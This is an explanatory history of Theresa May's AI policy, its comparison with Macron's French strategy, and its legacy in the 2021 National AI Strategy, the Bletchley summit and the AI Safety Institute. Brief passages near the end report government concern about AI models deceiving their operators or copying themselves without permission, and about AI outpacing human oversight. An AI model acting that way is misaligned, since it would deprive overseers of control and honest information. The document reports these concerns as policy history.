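# Theresa May's AI agenda and its legacy in UK AI safety policy

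## What May's government said and set up, 2017 to 2019

Theresa May was Conservative prime minister of the United Kingdom from July 2016 to July 2019. Her government put public money into artificial intelligence (AI), set up three new AI bodies, and promised that Britain would lead the world in using AI safely and ethically. May repeated that promise on 25 January 2018 in a speech at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. Her successors published a National AI Strategy in 2021, then in 2023 hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and founded an AI Safety Institute. This later policy uses similar wording to May's, but that alone doesn't show how much of it came from hers.

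### Before Davos

May took office weeks after the June 2016 referendum, in which Britain voted to leave the European Union. Leaving would free Britain to write its own technology rules, though May did not plan to use much of that freedom. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes her as an advocate of a "soft Brexit" that kept British rules fairly close to European ones.

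May's government first approached AI as economic policy. In March 2017 ministers announced an independent review of the AI industry under Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of BenevolentTech. When the review came out on 15 October, the UK government (2017) presented it as a plan to "stay ahead of the competition". The review, titled *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*, proposed stronger institutions, more skilled people and easier access to data.

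The ethics part of the agenda began separately, in the Conservatives' 2017 election manifesto. The manifesto promised a "Data Use and Ethics Commission" to advise regulators and Parliament on how to prevent the abuse of data, according to *UK electoral manifestos set out conflicting regulatory visions*, a comparison of the party programmes by the IAPP, a privacy association. A month after the election, Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, asked in the House of Lords what plans ministers had for the commission, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 10th July 2017* (2017). Lord Ashton, the minister, replied that the government was committed to "a sound ethical framework".

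The UK government's *Industrial Strategy* (2017), a white paper on raising productivity after Brexit, brought the two strands together. Ministers released it on 27 November 2017, five days after the Budget, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *UK government unveils new Industrial Strategy* (2017) records. It set out four "Grand Challenges" in which Britain could lead the world: AI and data, clean growth, the future of mobility, and the needs of an ageing society. Of the four priorities for AI, three concerned innovation, productivity and skills, and the other was to "lead the world in safe and ethical use of data and artificial intelligence". The main means of pursuing that last priority was a new advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), with £9 million. At the launch, the government quoted May describing AI and big data as among "the big opportunities of our time".

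### The speech of 25 January 2018

May's Davos speech opened with free trade and then turned to technology, presenting AI first as a benefit (*PM's speech at Davos 2018*, official UK government transcript, 2018). She cited a test in which machine learning had cut unnecessary breast cancer surgery by a third, and asked her audience to imagine self-driving cars making roads safer. She then argued that Britain was already ahead, pointing to DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, and to a new AI start-up every week for the previous three years. She also said the country ranked first in the world for its readiness to bring AI into public services. The government was spending £45 million on additional PhDs in AI and related subjects, to create at least 200 extra places a year by 2020–21.

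In the BBC's *UK PM seeks 'safe and ethical' artificial intelligence*, Rory Cellan-Jones questioned the claim to leadership. He agreed that some of the world's leading AI scientists were in London and Cambridge, but pointed out that they worked for Amazon and Google. The United States and China were also investing far more. Readiness to use AI in public services is a narrow measure of leadership, with little bearing on who develops the technology or sets the rules for it.

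May discussed AI ethics near the end of her address, in three sentences of about 100 words. They probably took less than a minute of the 25-minute recording on the World Economic Forum's page for *Special Address by Theresa May, Prime Minister of the United Kingdom* (2018). She wanted rules and standards for the responsible use of AI, "such as by ensuring that algorithms don't perpetuate the human biases of their developers". She also wanted the CDEI to work with other countries on a common understanding of "safe, ethical and innovative" deployment. She said Britain would join the World Economic Forum's new council on AI to help shape how the world governed the technology.

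May gave online platforms roughly eight times as many words. She called on companies to remove terrorist and child abuse material automatically, criticised the messaging service Telegram by name, raised the issue of social media firms' legal liability and urged shareholders to put pressure on the companies. She also used the phrase "innovation-friendly regulation" in this part of the speech, when discussing the Digital Charter, a set of principles for the internet. She explained it as regulation that would make Britain the best place to start a digital business and "the safest place to be online". The phrase is easily misread as a statement about how to regulate AI.

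The World Economic Forum's press summary of May's speech, *Prime Minister Theresa May Says UK is Open for Trade with Countries* (2018), puts trade and platforms first. British reporters made more of the AI passage. The BBC and Computer Weekly's *Theresa May wants UK to be world leader in 'ethical AI'* both put it in the headline, and both quoted May on a "greatest test" of leadership for our time, words that do not appear in the official transcript. Some of the speech's reputation as a statement on AI ethics therefore comes from the press coverage.

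### What "safe and ethical" meant

Bias was the only harm May named in her passage on AI governance. Elsewhere she acknowledged fears about jobs and about people with "malevolent intentions" exploiting new technologies, but she discussed the second fear only in terms of what criminals and terrorists post online. The Industrial Strategy had applied the word "safe" to personal data, which organisations should use in a way "both safe and fair to individuals".

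Officials gave the fullest account in June 2018, in the UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018). They proposed six themes for the new body:

- targeting, meaning the use of data to predict and influence how people behave
- fairness, including bias that algorithms pick up from past data
- transparency, or whether anyone can explain an automated decision
- liability when an autonomous system causes harm
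- access to data
- intellectual property and ownership

Under transparency, the officials asked when people should "retain human control over decision-making". This is the closest the list comes to today's worry about losing control of AI, but they had in mind software that rejects a job application without explanation, or a tool that reproduces inequities in criminal justice. They did not mention systems that their makers could no longer correct or shut down, or AI that helped someone commit mass murder.

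Those ideas were already in circulation. Stephen Hawking had warned in 2014 that AI could end the human race, and the BBC repeated his warning in its report on the speech. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which studies such dangers, welcomed May's announcement. In Westminster, however, May's narrow sense of "safe" was the usual one at the time. As Ritchie and colleagues recount, a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines in its April 2018 report and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The UK government's reply to the committee began with what AI could do for efficiency, productivity and innovation.

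### The new bodies and the money

Little of the AI programme May presented at Davos was new. Computer Weekly reported that she "reiterated" existing plans, and the BBC noted that the CDEI had already been announced in the Budget. The seat on the World Economic Forum's council appears to have been the only new AI commitment. The table lists the main measures and the progress ministers reported in the UK government's *AI Sector Deal* (2019), a review of the programme's first year.

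| Measure | First commitment | Money | Position in May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | November 2017, before the speech | £9 million | At work on an interim basis |
| Additional AI PhDs | November 2017, before the speech | £45 million | 16 new training centres on the way, first students still to start |
| Office for AI | November 2017, before the speech | No separate figure | At work inside government |
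| AI Council | November 2017, before the speech | No separate figure | Chair in place, first meeting still to come |
| AI Sector Deal | Promised November 2017, agreed April 2018 | Up to £0.95 billion | One year into delivery |

The largest item was the UK government's *AI Sector Deal* (2018), an agreement with industry that ministers described as their response to Hall and Pesenti. Its headline figure combined up to £603 million of newly allocated money, including contributions from companies and universities, with up to £342 million from existing budgets. The CDEI's £9 million was about 1 per cent of that sum, which suggests that the government gave ethics a much lower priority than growth.

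Two of the new bodies were set up to deliver the deal. The Office for AI was a civil service unit shared by the business and digital departments. The AI Council brought together people from industry and academia to provide leadership for the sector. The entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub chaired it, and Hall was its "skills champion". Ministers had planned its first meeting for the second quarter of 2018. A year later they were promising it for the summer of 2019, by which time May was leaving office.

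May gave the CDEI a budget and an international audience, but she did not originate the idea. Officials traced it to the manifesto pledge and to earlier calls from learned societies and a Commons committee. The British Academy wrote in its *Response to Prime Minister's speech on national centre for ethical oversight* (2018) that the plan reflected its joint proposal with the Royal Society for a "stewardship body". The trade association techUK called the centre "our recommendation". The Royal Statistical Society had been campaigning for a Council for Data Ethics, according to its *RSS responds to consultation regarding new data ethics centre*.

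Roger Taylor, who chaired the exams regulator Ofqual, became the centre's first chair in June 2018. Ministers named the board that November in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), their response to the consultation, which had drawn replies from more than 100 organisations and individuals. Some businesses thought the plans emphasised ethics too much and innovation too little, while some charities and academics worried that a body so close to industry would struggle to challenge bad practice. Ministers answered that ethics and innovation were "mutually supporting".

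The government supported the centre's independence more firmly in principle than in practice. It said it would give the centre a statutory basis, and officials had suggested that the centre might eventually need the power to demand information from companies. In the meantime, the centre was an advisory committee of the digital department. Civil servants staffed it, and its chair had to agree each year's work with the Secretary of State. Its first two assignments, on bias in algorithmic decisions and on the use of data to shape what people see online, closely followed the 2018 meaning of "safe and ethical".

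### Advice first, and regulators already in place

Later writers call this approach ethics-led, meaning that it responded to the risks of AI first with principles, advice and public trust rather than new law. In the 2018 consultation, the government reasoned that people would use AI if they trusted it, and would trust it if organisations used it ethically, so ethical guidance would help the industry grow. Heavy regulation could prevent useful products, and officials described an "ethical imperative" not to constrain innovation by accident. The approach was weak on compliance. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, an international survey of such policies, Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019) asked whether anyone could enforce ethics statements or build them into working systems. The CDEI had no authority of its own to do either.

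May's government left enforcement to existing regulators, each covering AI in its own field, with no AI-specific law or regulator. The Information Commissioner's Office, for example, dealt with automated decisions that used personal data, while financial rules covered trading algorithms. Officials argued that it was often the use of a technology that needed governing, not the technology itself. The CDEI would look for gaps and advise on how to fill them, and any new powers would probably go to the existing regulators. This division of labour is sensible when a harm falls within a regulator's field, but it leaves nobody responsible for examining a general-purpose system before anyone has put it to a particular use.

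In April 2019 May's ministers proposed a new regulator for online harms, but they did not think AI needed one. Ritchie and colleagues describe her approach as "agile" and credit Boris Johnson's government with rebranding it as "pro-innovation" in 2021, although officials had already written of a "proportionate pro-innovation approach to regulation" in the 2018 consultation.

### Three tests of a legacy

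Shared phrases of this kind are weak evidence of descent. Two governments may use the same words because one learned from the other, or because both wanted investment and had the same civil service drafting their papers. A later policy counts as part of May's legacy if it passes at least one of three tests:

1. A later actor names the earlier policy as a source. Officials did this for the CDEI's own ancestors when they listed the manifesto pledge and the learned societies' reports.
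2. An institution or its people carry over. Hall's move from the 2017 review to the AI Council is a small example from within May's own term.
3. A later government knowingly retains a policy choice. It has to have looked at the alternatives and kept what it found, so merely failing to legislate is not enough.

Resemblance alone is not enough to pass any of these tests. Even identical wording is not enough, because "safe" AI in 2018 meant AI that treated people fairly and earned their trust.

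## May's approach and Macron's AI for Humanity strategy compared

On 29 March 2018, two months after Davos, President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy for France called AI for Humanity. Like May's programme, it promised research funding, more PhDs, better access to data and ethical AI. France had no reason to carry out a British agenda, so the shared features were probably common among mid-sized European countries at the time. Finding them in later UK policy would therefore be weak evidence of May's influence.

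The dates also make it unlikely that May's Davos speech inspired the French strategy. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe commissioned the report behind it on 8 September 2017, more than four months before she spoke. Britain's AI Sector Deal came four weeks after Macron's announcement, but British ministers had promised it the previous November. The two governments worked in parallel, with some contact between them. Cédric Villani, who led the French report, visited Britain during his research. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018), he later told French parliamentarians that Jérôme Pesenti, co-author of the British review of 2017, was a French researcher who had played a key role in the British strategy.

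### Villani's report and Macron's strategy

Villani was a prize-winning mathematician and a member of parliament for Macron's party. His team included a computer scientist, a defence engineer and staff from the French Digital Council, a government advisory body. They worked for six months, held more than 300 interviews and travelled to Palo Alto, Beijing, Berlin and Tel Aviv, among other places. An online consultation drew 1,639 participants. Villani's report covered more topics than the British review of the AI industry, with separate parts on jobs, the environment, ethics and diversity.

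Villani's *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argued mainly that countries leading in AI would capture much of the value in other industries and control the systems those industries relied on, so other countries would lose some independence. Villani thought this was already happening, and described France and Europe as "cybercolonies" in many respects. Because a few very large companies held most of the useful data, he wanted the state to help others share data, to act as a trusted third party between them, and in some cases to force companies to open data of public interest. He also wanted public investment to concentrate on health, transport, the environment and defence.

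Macron adopted part of this. He promised €1.5 billion of public money over his five-year term, a network of four or five research institutes coordinated by Inria, the national computer science institute, and twice as many students trained in AI. Researchers in public posts would be allowed to spend half their time on private projects, up from a fifth. He also promised to open public data, and the government launched a Health Data Hub for sharing medical data that October. He was more cautious about privately held data. PSA BDP's *Macron eyes AI at European level* (2018) reported that he hoped to start a European debate on "access for general interest purposes to massive private databases".

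In the speech Macron called AI an ethical revolution as well as an economic one, according to Digital Watch's *French president launches national AI strategy*. He wanted algorithms to be transparent, partly so that people would trust them. He said more about sovereignty in a WIRED interview published two days later, arguing that private companies drove AI in the United States, while in China a government with different values collected the data. He said Europe had to help develop the technology if it wanted to make its own choices about privacy and individual freedom. He also said France would open up the results of publicly funded projects and encourage private companies to make their algorithms transparent too.

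| | May's programme | Macron's AI for Humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose given for AI | Growth and better public services, with ethics to keep public trust | Growth and the common good, with independence from foreign technology |
| Role of the state | Partner and adviser to business | Organiser of research, data and priority sectors |
| Money | Up to £0.95 billion from government, companies and universities, with no single end date | €1.5 billion of public money for 2018 to 2022, defence included |
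| Ethics body | CDEI, an advisory committee of the digital department | An independent advisory committee, as Villani proposed, and an international expert panel |
| Regulation | Existing regulators, with the CDEI looking for gaps | EU data protection law, transparent algorithms and room for companies to experiment |
| International forum | World Economic Forum | The EU, and the G7 for the expert panel |

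### Comparing the money

France was probably planning to spend more public money on civilian AI than Britain, though how much more is hard to tell. The British package, a civilian agreement with industry, was worth about €1.1 billion at 2018 exchange rates, including contributions from companies and universities. The French plan was worth about €1.5 billion, all of it public money. Of that, €410 million was for defence and security, which left about €1.1 billion for civilian AI.

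Campus France, the agency that promotes French universities abroad, lists another €500 million from private sources in its summary, *Strategy on artificial intelligence*. France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, later found no reliable figure for private funding in the first phase. Its report, *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), also found that the state had committed about €1.27 billion of the €1.53 billion it had planned. Research received €588 million, more than planned, but support for the wider economy fell from €390 million to €114 million, and the €128 million for university courses below doctoral level was dropped.

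French officials paid for most of the strategy with existing funds and redirected ministry budgets, so that they could make announcements quickly. Part of the British deal was not new money either.

Ethics was a small part of spending in both countries, and the French spending plan had no separate heading for it. However, the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018) sets out about €30 million over three years for a "grand challenge" on making AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable. That was about three times the CDEI's £9 million, and the grand challenge was the measure in either programme closest to the technical testing that Britain began in 2023.

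### Was British ethics advice and French ethics sovereignty?

Britain and France both set up advisory bodies on AI ethics, so contrasting British advice with French sovereignty is misleading. Villani proposed a committee, modelled on the one that already advised the French government on medical ethics, to give opinions to ministers and citizens. He left open whether it should be a new body or a branch of the existing one. France chose a branch in December 2019, with a pilot committee on digital ethics. Like the CDEI, it had no power to make a company change its product.

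The two countries also had much the same binding law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, when Britain was still a member. Villani was satisfied with the protection it offered and worried only that it might penalise innovators. Both governments wanted to let companies experiment, for example with self-driving cars. May also spoke of new legislation, but for social media platforms and employment.

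May's and Macron's governments had similar ideas of what could go wrong. Villani told parliament that AI becoming autonomous would not be a danger for a long time, and he believed the leading experts agreed. He was more concerned about inequality, biased data and the targeted manipulation of voters. May's government understood "safe" AI in much the same way, so the later British concern with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, had no real precedent in either programme.

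France showed more concern about sovereignty than Britain did, but both May and Macron put talent and investment first. May praised DeepMind as a successful British company without mentioning that Google owned it. Cédric Villani, who led the report behind Macron's strategy, saw benefits in foreign laboratories but worried that they might hire away France's public researchers. The French government did not try to keep them out. Samsung, Fujitsu and DeepMind announced research centres in France around the time of the strategy, and Facebook gave $3 million towards the state's new AI supercomputer. When a member of the public asked Villani whether this contradicted the aim of French leadership, he replied that protectionism would waste the momentum that had attracted the companies.

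Ethics also helped both countries compete with richer rivals. France's research and digital ministers wrote that the country's leadership in AI would come partly from its values, since several models of digital society were possible. A claim to lead on ethics suited the UK because it could not outspend the United States or China, though May named neither country when she discussed AI at Davos.

The programmes differed on the role of the state. In *Theresa May's Davos address in full* (2018), May credited "free and competitive markets" with driving innovation and gave government the job of creating the right conditions. Villani noted that the British wanted large companies to help pay for university courses. He expected much more resistance to that in France, where people saw education as partly the state's job. French ministers also chose priority sectors and tried to organise the supply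 of data. May's Industrial Strategy was interventionist by her party's standards, but less so than the French strategy.

Academic research comparing national AI strategies supports this reading, although it covers France more than Britain. In HIIG's *Global AI race* (2018), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of the Berlin internet institute compared France with the United States and China. They found that the governments all wanted to become research hubs and economic leaders but differed in focus and values. France gave the state a leading role, the Trump administration wanted to remove barriers to innovation, and China combined markets with party control. Bareis and Katzenbach also argued that such strategies mix policy with national storytelling, often with grand aims and few details.

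Macron turned little of Villani's report into commitments. In his speech he mentioned only two of its four priority sectors, health and transport, and left out its proposals on vocational training. The Cour des comptes also found limited follow-through seven years later, when about a third of Villani's recommendations were still largely undone. May's programme, with its delayed AI Council, had the same weakness on a smaller scale.

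### Different forums, then different laws

In September 2017, May and Macron convened a meeting at the United Nations with Italy's prime minister on removing terrorist content from the internet, but on AI they looked to different partners. May, who was preparing to take Britain out of the EU, chose the World Economic Forum's new council, where governments sat alongside companies. Villani thought France could not keep its place in AI without Europe. He told parliament that Britain had moved first but Brexit had left its position confused, so France would have to lead the European effort.

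Macron also wanted an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He developed the idea with Canada through the G7, and in 2020 it became the Global Partnership on AI, with Britain as a founding member. In *Remarks by President of France Emmanuel Macron* (2020), he recalled launching the initiative with the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau. His original idea is closer than anything May proposed at Davos to the scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park in 2023.

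The larger divergence came with the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for high-risk ones and has separate rules for general-purpose models. France had to apply it as an EU member, but the French were divided over how strict it should be. The CSNP (2024), a parliamentary commission on digital affairs, described a split between those who wanted very strong protection for individual rights and those who wanted minimal rules that would not hold back research. It said generative AI had deepened the split.

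By then Macron's government was leaning towards lighter rules. France now had an AI company to protect, the Paris start-up Mistral AI, founded in 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. This was close to Britain's voluntary approach at the time. The proposal failed, and in December EU negotiators agreed on binding duties, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced. France held back its support until February 2024, then voted for the Act with the other member states.

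France has binding AI law today largely because it belongs to the EU. AI for Humanity favoured a European approach to ethics, and French officials helped build support for one, but Macron tried to weaken the rules when they threatened a French company. A British government still in the EU might well have done the same. Brexit therefore explains at least part of the difference between the two countries' laws, however differently May and Macron talked about ethics in 2018.

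### The Paris summit of February 2025

Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The French government presented it as building on the earlier summits in Britain and South Korea, in a statement carried by IEU Monitoring (2025). But the emphasis had moved from the dangers of frontier AI to investment, jobs and public benefit. According to *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI* (Hallam, 2025), Macron promised to develop AI as quickly as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral, at a time when Europe risked falling behind the United States and China.

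About 60 countries and international bodies, including China and India, signed the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States.

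The 2025 declaration called for ethical, safe and trustworthy AI, which is very close to what May had asked for at Davos. The British government turned it down because it wanted more about security, a subject May had barely connected with AI.

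## What the 2021 strategy, the Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute inherited

The National AI Strategy of 2021 owes more to May's government than the Bletchley Park summit of 2023 or the AI Safety Institute (AISI) does. Ministers wrote that they were building on her programme, and bodies she set up helped to produce the strategy. The summit had more recent causes. The institute was a new kind of organisation, but ministers founded it under an older policy of having no AI-specific law or regulator.

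### The National AI Strategy

Boris Johnson's government published the strategy in September 2021, two years after May left office. It was a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower", and it had three aims. Ministers would invest in the people, data, computing power and finance that AI developers needed, help every region and industry to benefit from AI, and govern the technology in a way that protected the public and encouraged innovation.

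The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) credits the 2017 Industrial Strategy with supporting many of Britain's successes in AI, and one of its sections is titled "From Sector Deal to AI Strategy". It also lists more than £2.3 billion of public investment in AI since 2014, including 16 doctoral training centres and 1,000 PhDs over five years. The PhD figure matches May's promise at Davos of 200 extra places a year. David Cameron was prime minister in 2014, so the strategy does not treat May as the start of British AI policy.

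May's institutions also helped shape and deliver the 2021 strategy. In January 2021 the AI Council published a roadmap with 16 recommendations, in which it mainly asked for a national AI strategy that built on the Sector Deal's investments. The Office for AI then published the strategy and took charge of delivering it. The CDEI was to draw up a plan for AI assurance, meaning the audits, certificates and other checks that help outsiders judge whether a system is trustworthy. Its review of bias in algorithms, begun under May, was part of the case for that work.

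A smaller commitment that May made at Davos probably survived as well. She had announced a partnership with the World Economic Forum on how public bodies should buy AI responsibly. By 2021, officials had written guidelines for buying AI, and the government's purchasing agency had used them to design an ethics check for suppliers.

The strategy is therefore part of May's legacy, because ministers named her programme as a source and her institutions did much of the work. Some of this continuity is unremarkable, since Johnson led the same party and kept the same civil service, and few governments abolish advisory bodies that are only two or three years old.

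Unlike May's programme, the 2021 strategy addressed the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that can do most things people can do but pursues goals they did not intend. Ministers wrote that they took this risk seriously. Their first concern was still the effects of existing systems, but they asked the Office for AI to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks, and planned to work with national security officials and researchers on preventing catastrophes. Ritchie and colleagues describe an earlier sign of this interest in Johnson's 2019 speech to the United Nations, in which he wondered whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". The speech did not lead to immediate action.

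### "Agile" regulation becomes "pro-innovation"

Johnson's ministers also kept the policy of leaving AI to existing regulators, which May's government had adopted but not invented. In April 2017 the Royal Society argued against overarching rules for machine learning, while accepting that some uses might need restrictions. A year later the House of Lords committee on AI wrote that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". The government agreed in its reply of June 2018 and promised "an agile approach to regulation" that would encourage innovation and help new industries grow without putting the public or the environment at risk.

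Ritchie and colleagues argue that Johnson's government rebranded this "agile" approach as a "pro-innovation" one. Unlike May, Johnson looked to Brexit for economic benefits and took a more permissive line on technology. In July 2021 Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for digital policy, introduced a plan for digital regulation as "a path that is pro-innovation" and said that leaving the EU had made it possible. Like May, Dowden wanted to show that Britain was open for business, even though his own officials admitted that many digital companies were operating without appropriate safeguards.

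The 2018 reply supports their argument, since ministers were already describing agile regulation as a way to promote innovation. It also suggests that the rebranding was modest, because May's officials had used the phrase "pro-innovation" too. The newer claim was that Brexit made such regulation possible.

The 2021 strategy is better evidence than a change of label that Johnson's ministers had thought about the policy itself. In it they quoted the 2018 position and said they would test it against two alternatives: removing existing rules that held back innovation, or adding AI-specific principles or rules that applied to every sector.

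Ministers gave several reasons for leaving AI to existing regulators. The harms that AI causes are often extensions of older problems, and it is hard to say where the AI part of a system begins and ends. An individual regulator can also respond faster than a government trying to design one set of rules for the whole economy. But ministers also acknowledged that regulators might contradict one another or leave gaps between their responsibilities, and that data protection law might come to dominate a subject much wider than personal data.

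The government gave its first answer in a July 2022 policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. The paper left existing regulators in charge and gave them a common set of principles. It asked them to focus on serious risks rather than "hypothetical" ones, and to try guidance or voluntary measures before imposing new burdens. It also repeated the argument May's officials had made in 2018, that regulators should govern the use of AI rather than the technology itself.

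The common principles had forerunners from May's time. The Lords committee suggested five principles for a code covering all sectors, and British officials helped develop the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in May 2019. Ritchie and colleagues note that British government reports drew on the OECD's version for years afterwards.

Ministers had promised a full white paper for early 2022. Johnson resigned that summer, his successor, Liz Truss, lasted 49 days, and Rishi Sunak's government published the paper in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Officials recognised that foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind such chatbots, might not fit a scheme that regulated particular uses. But they decided it would be "premature" to regulate these models specifically, because new rules could stifle innovation and slow the adoption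 of AI.

By this point two governments had considered the alternatives and kept existing regulators in charge. Relying on existing regulators is the clearest example of a policy choice from May's time that lasted, though she shares the credit with the Lords committee and the Royal Society.

### The Bletchley summit

The Lords committee's April 2018 report also proposed that the government hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019. Governments, companies, academics and civil society would take part "on as equal a footing as possible" and agree on a common framework for developing and using AI ethically. Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Ritchie and colleagues write that the committee's idea "eventually came to pass".

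May's ministers did little to bring about the summit that the committee had recommended. They replied to the recommendation in two paragraphs, which neither accepted nor refused it and did not mention a summit. They wrote that the CDEI, the Office for AI and the AI Council would show global leadership, then described the money in the Sector Deal.

When the Lords debated the report that November, in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, the committee's chair, Clement-Jones (2018), gave the government a "mixed scorecard". He criticised its answers on healthcare, skills and autonomous weapons, but did not mention the summit. The minister who replied, Lord Henley (2018), did not mention it either. His examples of international work were May's procurement partnership with the World Economic Forum and a technology partnership with India.

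Events in 2022 and 2023 explain the summit much better. ChatGPT came out within weeks of Sunak taking office and had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

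The chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the statement published in May 2023. They met Sunak that month, discussed how severe the risk of extinction was, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. Sunak announced one in June.

Ritchie and colleagues say the executives were echoing the Lords committee. The two proposals were similar, but that does not show that the executives or Sunak took the idea from a report published five years earlier. The meeting in May 2023 is a simpler explanation. Theresa May's wish for Britain to help set the world's rules on AI is also too general to count as a cause, since most British governments would want the same.

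The Lords committee had wanted an ethical framework for AI in general, but the declaration signed at the Bletchley summit drew attention to the risks of frontier AI in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. Its 29 signatories included China, the United States and the EU. Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean much less, so they invited it despite opposition from some Conservatives. Governments and developers also agreed to cooperate on testing models, and the participants commissioned a scientific report and planned further summits.

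### How "safety" changed

Clement-Jones told the Lords in 2018 that his committee was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk", meaning that it did not predict doom. He believed people could avoid or reduce AI's risks, and spoke mainly about biased data, jobs, privacy and public trust.

His committee worried that criminals might misuse AI research. It recommended that applicants for public research money explain how others could misuse their work. The government's research funding agency agreed with the concern but said its existing ethics reviews would cover it. Ministers also promised to consider AI when writing their cyber security research strategy. These exchanges were the closest British policy came in 2018 to the later interest in dangerous capabilities.

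Five years later the government was planning to test for such capabilities directly. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), officials listed four priorities for testing models:

- whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks, acquire weapons or spread disinformation on a large scale
- harm to society, including bias, manipulation and loss of privacy
- how well a model's safeguards stand up to people trying to break them
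- loss of control, for example if a model deceives its operators or copies itself without permission

Bias, the only harm May had named when she spoke about governing AI, was now one of several social harms. In the same passage, officials named the CDEI, which May had promoted, as one of several organisations whose work the new institute would build on. That acknowledgement covers only a small part of AISI's work.

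Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, gave a different account of AISI's origins in her foreword. She called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and referred to the questions Alan Turing had asked about thinking machines 73 years earlier.

### From taskforce to AI Safety Institute

AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which was part of a plan for economic growth. Sunak's government announced £100 million for the taskforce in 2023 to develop Britain's own capabilities in foundation models and encourage the wide use of safe and reliable ones. Ministers modelled it on the taskforce that had obtained vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic.

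They changed the taskforce's direction within months. In June they appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the letter calling for a pause, and told the taskforce to concentrate on safety. They renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, then turned it into AISI at the time of the Bletchley summit. AISI's institutional origins therefore go back to 2023, or to 2020 if one counts the vaccine taskforce.

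| | CDEI under May | AISI at its founding |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Advising ministers on the ethics of data and AI, and finding gaps in regulation | Testing advanced AI models and researching ways to make them safer |
| Money | £9 million | £100 million, first announced for the taskforce |
| Early leader | Roger Taylor, chair of the exams regulator | Ian Hogarth, who had led the taskforce |
| Staff | Civil servants | Included recruits from leading AI companies |
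| Information from companies | No power to demand it | Access to models by voluntary agreement |
| Power to block a product | None | None |

AISI started with about 11 times as much money as the CDEI, although the two sums may not cover the same number of years. Ritchie and colleagues add that AISI had far more funding than its American and EU equivalents. The CDEI and AISI had different leaders. Some less senior staff may have moved from the CDEI to AISI, but AISI needed people who could test advanced models, and it hired several from the companies that built them.

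The most important practical difference was that AISI could examine a new model before its public release, if the company agreed, whereas the CDEI studied how organisations used data and algorithms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised "a testing institute that moves as quickly as a tech startup". Anthropic had chosen to cooperate, so his praise is good evidence that AISI worked quickly, but little evidence of what would happen if a company refused.

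AISI inherited its place in the regulatory system. Officials wrote that it was "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions about releasing models. Its research would inform the approach set out in the 2023 white paper, which left enforcement to existing regulators.

Sunak had considered going further. Shortly before the summit, he said the country should not rely on AI developers "marking their own homework". But he also said Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not fully understand. AISI's lack of statutory powers was therefore a deliberate continuation of the policy May's government had adopted in 2018.

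But the reasons for waiting had changed. May's ministers thought existing regulators could deal with most of the problems, with some advice from the CDEI. Sunak was less sure that anyone understood the technology well enough to regulate it, and he wanted AISI to supply the missing knowledge. His argument was weaker than May's in one respect, because it would lose force as AISI learned more.

### AISI in late 2026

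The Labour government, which had replaced Sunak's, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the same month that Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. Security had been within AISI's remit from the beginning, and the new name gave it more prominence.

By late 2026 AISI was advising the prime minister directly. On 29 November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, who had taken office in July. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that they also saw "no reliable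 evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day. Byrne (2026), one of his questioners, published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham told the MPs that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. He called AISI "a global asset" and credited Sunak with establishing it.

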